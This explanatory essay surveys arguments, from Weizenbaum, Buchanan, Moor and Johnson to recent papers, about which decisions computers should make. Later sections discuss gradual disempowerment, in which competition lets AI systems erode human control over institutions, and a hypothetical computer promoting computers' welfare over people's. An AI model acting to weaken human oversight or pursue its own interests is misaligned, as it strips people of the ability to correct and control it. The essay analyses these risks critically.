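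He was right about the spying. In 2015 *The Intercept* published documents leaked by Edward Snowden showing that the agency could turn recorded calls into rough, searchable text. He was partly right about the armed forces, since Eurofighter Typhoon pilots can operate some of the plane's systems by voice. But he was wrong about the cost. OpenAI released Whisper, a good speech recognition program, for free in 2022. Many hospitals now use such programs to write up appointments, and deaf people can read live captions on an ordinary phone.

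Lederberg had predicted that machines that could interpret speech might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but that they might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. He therefore did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in deciding which innovations are dangerous. Neither man foresaw that these machines might transcribe words nobody had said. In 2024 the computer scientist Allison Koenecke and her colleagues found such phrases or whole sentences in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts.

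The effects of speech recognition were as hard to foresee as Weizenbaum claimed. But his rule gives much more weight to unforeseen harms than to unforeseen benefits. It would have allowed captions for deaf people if somebody in 1976 had shown they met a pressing need, but few people then imagined a phone that could produce them. A law against wiretapping looks like a better remedy, because it prevents the harm and keeps the captions. Weizenbaum could fairly answer that the public learned what the agency could do only from a leak.

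Buchanan objected that the guidelines would stop far too much research, because work on energy, communication, transport and "almost anything interesting enough to be applied in the next century" would have unforeseeable side effects or possible uses against life. He also thought they ignored the value of finding out what computers can't do, which researchers learn partly by trying. Weizenbaum's allowance for careful thought and pressing needs weakens the first objection, but it also means that applying his rule requires weighing harms against benefits, and people can disagree about the result.

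### Treating people as whole persons

Weizenbaum's book offers many examples and few explicit arguments. Buchanan had some misgivings about compressing 280 pages into a few lines, but he reconstructed the main argument like this:

1. It is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, or to cause others to do so.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they have to ignore the parts of human experience that language can't describe.
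3. Therefore it is wrong to have computers deal with human affairs, meaning tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan used voting as a counterexample to the first step. Someone who counts ballots should know nothing about the voters, not even their names. This treats voters as much less than whole persons, and it protects them, because an employer can't punish people for votes he can't trace to them. Many universities hide students' names from examiners for a similar reason.

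Weizenbaum wrote that "An individual is dehumanized whenever he is treated as less than a whole person", and told McCarthy that this was simply a statement of fact. "Whenever" is too strong for voting, and it fits badly with his own view that a surgeon has to be detached while operating. Immanuel Kant made the more careful claim that nobody should treat people *merely* as a means, which leaves a customer free to use a baker to get bread. On a similar reading of Weizenbaum, an office could ignore most of a person's life for a particular purpose, as long as it didn't treat her as only a file. A program could work out a benefit from the numbers on a form, provided the claimant could also explain her situation to somebody able to act on it.

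The argument also has a gap. To get from the second step to the third, Weizenbaum would need to show that nobody should deal with a human problem without fully understanding it. No person meets this standard. Parole board members may spend 20 minutes with a prisoner they have never met. If a computer only has to understand the problem as well as the people who now do the job, somebody has to compare the two, and the word "never" in the second step is no longer justified.

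The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. It accepts that computers might not make morally worse decisions, but argues that a computer isn't a moral agent, since it has never felt pain and can't grasp the full weight of reasons such as "torture is wrong". A prisoner who gets an unjust sentence from a judge can say that the judge wronged him, but if a program chose the sentence, there is nobody at the moment of decision he can say this to. However, somebody chose to install the program, and, as in the argument about responsibility in war, that person can still have wronged him. The institute's argument is therefore more persuasive as a reason to keep the responsible official close to the case than to keep computers out of it.

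### Can a conscience make policy?

Weizenbaum did not expect other people to adopt his list. He wrote that his judgements had "no moral force except on myself" (quoted in Goodreads' *Computer Power and Human Reason Quotes*). He wanted scientists to find the courage to refuse when an inner voice told them something was wrong.

Buchanan replied that we don't know what another person's conscience tells him, so we aren't necessarily safer for knowing that he has consulted it. Suppose two programmers working on a missile both follow their consciences, and one resigns while the other stays. A legislator who has to vote on the missile learns nothing from this unless the programmers explain their reasons.

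Weizenbaum was sometimes reluctant to explain his objections. He opposed research on recombinant DNA, in which biologists combine genes from different organisms, and asked in his book whether the duty to stop treating life as an object wasn't reason enough, a reason "that does not even have to be spoken". Buchanan called this irrational, because the public can't make informed decisions if scientists give no reasons for stopping research or for continuing it. McCarthy asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not committing an obscenity if nobody had defined the word.

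The biologists' own conduct supports Buchanan. In 1974 a group of them called for a halt to certain experiments, explaining that a modified microbe might escape and infect people. Because the reason was specific, other scientists could look for ways to deal with it. They agreed on containment methods at a conference in California in 1975, the American government issued rules the following year, and by 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria. A ban with an unstated reason could not have been lifted this way, because nobody would have known what had to change.

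McCarthy also objected to Weizenbaum's statement that people with a sure knowledge of themselves "do not need to ask what they should do". He found it menacing because somebody would have to judge who had this knowledge, and he thought that would take a priesthood. This baffled Weizenbaum, who had been criticising people who constantly ask experts what to do, and who thought that no priesthood is ever needed to settle moral questions. After rereading the passage, McCarthy accepted that Weizenbaum wasn't setting himself up as a judge. But he still thought that a vague saying attracts would-be priests once a group treats it as important. He had seen people in encounter groups, a kind of group therapy popular at the time, ask someone who he was and reject every answer as trivial or wrong.

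Weizenbaum was right that ordinary people don't need permission to refuse. Refusal has sometimes changed what an organisation does, mostly when people have given their reasons. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, saying the company shouldn't be in the business of war. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, which shows how easily a policy can be abandoned if it depends on the consciences of one company's staff.

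### "Render unto man"

Buchanan preferred a rule from Wiener's book *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964): "render unto man the things which are man's" and give the computer the things that belong to it. Wiener was adapting Jesus's answer to people who asked whether they should pay taxes to the Roman emperor. Jesus pointed to the emperor's head on the coin to show whose it was. Decisions carry no such mark, so applying the rule requires some other way to tell which belong to people and which to computers.

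Wiener's own answer was that brains can work with vague and half-formed ideas, as people do in poems and novels, while a computer would have to reject such material as formless. He limited this claim to the computers of his day. The line he drew between people and computers therefore depends on what computers can do, and it has moved a long way since language models began to write passable verse and answer badly worded questions.

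Buchanan took the rule as advice about design. He wanted programs to make their limits plain and give managers enough information to accept responsibility for the output. Drawing on Weizenbaum's book, he considered a manager competent if she understands the basis of the program's decisions and is able and willing to overrule them. A program is also less dangerous in anyone's hands if people can follow its reasoning and question its assumptions, as doctors could with MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics.

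This rule is more useful to an engineer than Weizenbaum's list, but it is hard for a manager to follow. Buchanan assumed that competent professionals would learn the limits of their tools before using them, but the experienced radiologists who followed a computer's wrong suggestions were competent by any ordinary standard. The rule also leaves out people who have no program of their own to question, such as the person whose benefit the manager has stopped.

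### Moor's dubious maxims

Moor tested three simple rules, which he called "dubious maxims", and found a case in which each would do harm.

**Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.** People enjoy running their own lives, and a computer that told them which shoe to put on first would make life worse even if it always chose well. But Moor thought that if a computer could choose treatments much better than doctors, the lives it would save would be a powerful moral argument for letting it decide, even if doctors wanted to go on choosing.

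Moor's example is a good reply to doctors who want to protect their role, but a much weaker reply to patients. A woman with cancer may refuse an operation that would give her the best chance of survival, and in most countries her doctors have to respect her refusal. The example therefore doesn't refute a narrower rule, that a computer should not take over a competent adult's decisions about her own body and way of life.

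Moor gave two counterexamples to the rule that **computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently**. Factory work and long space flights can be so boring or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions and spare people the experience. A robot that inspects a damaged nuclear reactor may miss things a trained engineer would see, but it is still the right choice if the radiation would kill the engineer. This argument depends on whom the mistakes harm. It would be much weaker if a computer spared an official an afternoon of boring work but wrongly refused benefits to poor people.

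**Computers should never make decisions that people can't override.** Moor thought this sounded the most reasonable of the three rules, especially to anyone who had read science fiction about computers enslaving people. He asked readers to imagine that computers drive cars with far fewer deaths than people do, and that the accident rate rises sharply whenever passengers take over. Suppose the computer crashes once every 10 million miles, while passengers take over for 1% of the distance and crash once every 100,000 miles. Passengers would then cause about as many crashes as the computer, so preventing them from taking over would roughly halve the total.

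The arithmetic is right only if taking over caused the crashes. Passengers are most likely to grab the wheel when something is already going wrong, and some of them would have crashed anyway. To justify locking the controls, an engineer would need to know what the computer would have done in the same emergencies.

Moor's imaginary cars now exist. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and passengers can ask the car to pull over but can't steer it. In 2025 the company's researchers reported that across 56.7 million miles its cars had been in about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same places. The comparison is Waymo's own, but it is the kind of evidence Moor asked for. Late that year the cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Texas, which is illegal because children may be crossing, and Waymo recalled its software to correct the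 fault.

The recall also shows that "override" can mean two things. A passenger couldn't overrule the car during the journey, but the company could change how every car behaved, and a regulator could have ordered it to. Moor's example is a good objection to a maxim that the passenger must be able to override the car, but not to a maxim that somebody must be able to correct or withdraw the system afterwards. The second maxim is enough for taxis because the damage from any single mistake is limited.

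### Moor's own rule

Moor concluded that people should treat computer decisions as a means to an end. For each kind of decision, they should find out how competent the computer is and whether using it would serve their goals better than using a person. But he argued that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or which of them should take priority. His examples of such goals were human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth.

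Moor's reason was that people judge all other decisions by these goals and have nothing further by which to judge the goals. A computer's record can show whether patients recovered on the antibiotics it chose, but no record could show that it had chosen the right ultimate purpose for humanity. Moor imagined a computer that promoted the welfare of computers at the expense of people. However skillfully it did this, people would still have good reason to stop it. Unlike Wiener's rule, Moor's doesn't depend on computers being bad at anything, so it would still hold if computers improved.

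Moor thought the rule would leave computers a great deal to do, because people's basic goals stay fairly constant. He even accepted that computers might one day make the major decisions about running society better than people do, and that some of the most humane decisions might come from computers. But his rule also covers priorities, which change all the time. In 2020 almost everyone wanted both to prevent deaths from Covid and to educate children, and governments had to decide how many weeks of school to give up to reduce infections. If computers aren't allowed to settle such questions, the rule excludes them from much of a cabinet's work.

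### Values inside ordinary decisions

The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2025) argues in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that computers can't be kept away from goals and values, because of what values are and how they are intertwined with computer decisions. If she is right, people can't set the goals themselves and leave computers to decide only how to reach them.

Even the choice of an antibiotic involves a conflict between goals. Suppose drug A cures 97 patients in 100 and drug B cures 95, but bacteria will become resistant to A if doctors use it routinely. Recommending A favors today's patients, while recommending B means two more failures in every 100 for the sake of people who will need A later. A programmer who leaves resistance out is still choosing between these goals, because the program then gives no weight to future patients.

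Moor could reply that a program may apply a priority without having chosen it. From 2005 to 2023 the United States ranked most patients waiting for a lung largely by a score of this form:

score = (days the patient would probably live in the next year with a transplant) − 2 × (days without one)

Suppose Ana would live 300 days with a transplant and 100 without, while Ben would live 220 days with one and 40 without. Ana would gain more days (200 against 180), but Ben gets the lung because his score is 220 − (2 × 40) = 140 and hers is 300 − (2 × 100) = 100. The 2 in the formula gives extra weight to people who will die soon without a transplant. A committee of doctors, patients and others chose this weighting after public debate, and later changed the system. The computer only did the arithmetic, so the system followed Moor's rule.

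It's harder to say who chose a priority when nobody noticed it. In 2019 the physician Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to pick out patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated the Black patients as healthier. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from about 18% to 47%. No person had decided that Black patients should wait until they were sicker, and it would be odd to say that the computer had.

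Johnson's objection therefore defeats Moor's rule if the rule means that computers may handle only value-free questions, because hardly any exist. The objection is weaker against a rule about what people must do. Officials can look for the trade-offs in a program, publish them and get approval from somebody with the authority to set them. If the program learned its weights from examples, officials may have to discover its priorities as researchers did with judges, by changing a single fact, such as a patient's age, and comparing the results. They won't find every trade-off that way, because they can test only the differences they think of.

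### Losing influence without handing it over

Moor's rule also depends on there being a moment when a computer decides our goals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any such moment, and even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Governments and economies serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. A government that lives on taxes from workers has reason to keep them healthy and educated, and one that depends on human soldiers has to consider that they may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did most of the work, the government could live on taxes from AI companies and police protests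 with machines. Citizens could still vote, but a government that ignored them would have much less to lose.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that checks every decision will lose business to one that lets its software act immediately, and a country that insists on human officials may fall behind its rivals. The effects also spread between institutions. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby against laws that would stop them. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to rely on a government that no longer needs them.

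Councillors could follow Moor's rule and still lose much of their control over a town. Suppose they let a program set the bus timetable, then handle planning applications, then draft the budget. They keep every decision about the town's goals, and each change improves the service. Twenty years later, nobody in the town hall can draft a budget, so the councillors choose among the three that the program has prepared. If they want a fourth, they need the program to check whether the town can afford it.

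The evidence for the political part of the argument is thin, because no state has yet been able to do without its people. Kulveit and colleagues point to governments that need taxpayers less because they live on oil revenue. Many of these governments are undemocratic, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and still is. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that growing oil income had not generally made countries more authoritarian, though others dispute their result. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to upset them. These examples suggest that votes and established institutions matter more than the theory implies, but they don't test it fully, since Norway still needs soldiers and pensioners have children who work.

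*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. People might notice the loss and slow AI development. *Gradual Disempowerment* answers that noticing may not be enough, because anyone who held back alone would be at a disadvantage.

The loss might also be hard to see. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people working with AI assistants will probably outcompete people working alone before fully independent AI does. Every piece of work would have a person's name on it, so a rule about what computers may decide would never apply, even if the work came to express values the person didn't hold. The same paper cautions that deferring to an AI system isn't necessarily a problem. Someone who follows a route planner, for example, still controls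 where she is going.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people have always delegated decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take the power back. By its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way of regaining it. The imaginary town is in trouble, but its loss isn't permanent by this standard because it could still hire an accountant. It could also require its staff to draft one budget a year without the program, for practice.

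Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the loss of human control, for example by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes and how complicated laws have become. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to get round it. The paper says that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss of control.

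### Applying the rules to six decisions

The table shows whether each rule would let a computer make the decision without a person deciding each case. Some entries are interpretations, because the rules are vague and their authors didn't discuss every case.

| Rule | Antibiotic choice | Prison sentence | Therapy | Benefits claim | Missile launch | National economic goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
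| Weizenbaum's three classes | Yes | No | No | Unclear | No | Probably not |
| "Whole person" argument | Yes | No | No | The arithmetic only | No | No |
| "Render unto man" | As an adviser | No | Set exercises only | The arithmetic only | No | No |
| Not what people want to decide | Not if the doctor or patient objects | No | If the patient agrees | Mostly yes | No | No |
| Not what people decide better | If trials support it | No clear test | If trials support it | Simple claims | No possible test | No test |
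| Not what people can't override | Yes | Yes, with an appeal | Yes | Yes, with a quick appeal | No | Yes, if parliament can change it |
| Moor's rule on basic goals | Yes, if competent | Only if people first rank the aims | Yes, if competent | Yes, if competent | Not forbidden in itself | No |

Moor's rule restricts sentencing by computer more than it first seems to. English law gives judges five purposes for sentencing, including punishment, the reduction of crime and the reform of offenders, and doesn't rank them. A judge who chooses between a long sentence and a short one with treatment is deciding which purpose matters more in that case. A computer that passed the sentence would also be choosing between goals, unless Parliament first decided how to weigh, say, an extra year in prison for a burglar against a slightly lower chance of another burglary. Legislators have mostly avoided this,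 perhaps because they couldn't agree.

Moor's rule is the weakest in the table on missiles. Launching one is a means to a goal such as national survival, so the rule doesn't forbid a computer from doing it. Moor would have to rely on his other requirement, that somebody demonstrate the computer's competence, which nobody can do without a nuclear war to test it in. Weizenbaum's rule against irreversible effects directly forbids computers from launching missiles, but it may be hard to follow. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that commanders in an arms race will conclude that AI should replace slower human operators, and that refusing it may look irresponsible. It also asks whether an AI system in control of dangerous weapons could ever disobey an order as a person can.

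Britain already divides its monetary policy much as Moor's rule would. The government sets a target for inflation, currently 2%, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rates to meet it. But if a computer took over the Bank's role, it would be deciding how many jobs the country should give up to lower inflation faster every time it changed rates. If inflation reaches 5%, for example, bringing it down in one year will usually eliminate more jobs than bringing it down in three, and the 2% target doesn't specify how fast to go.
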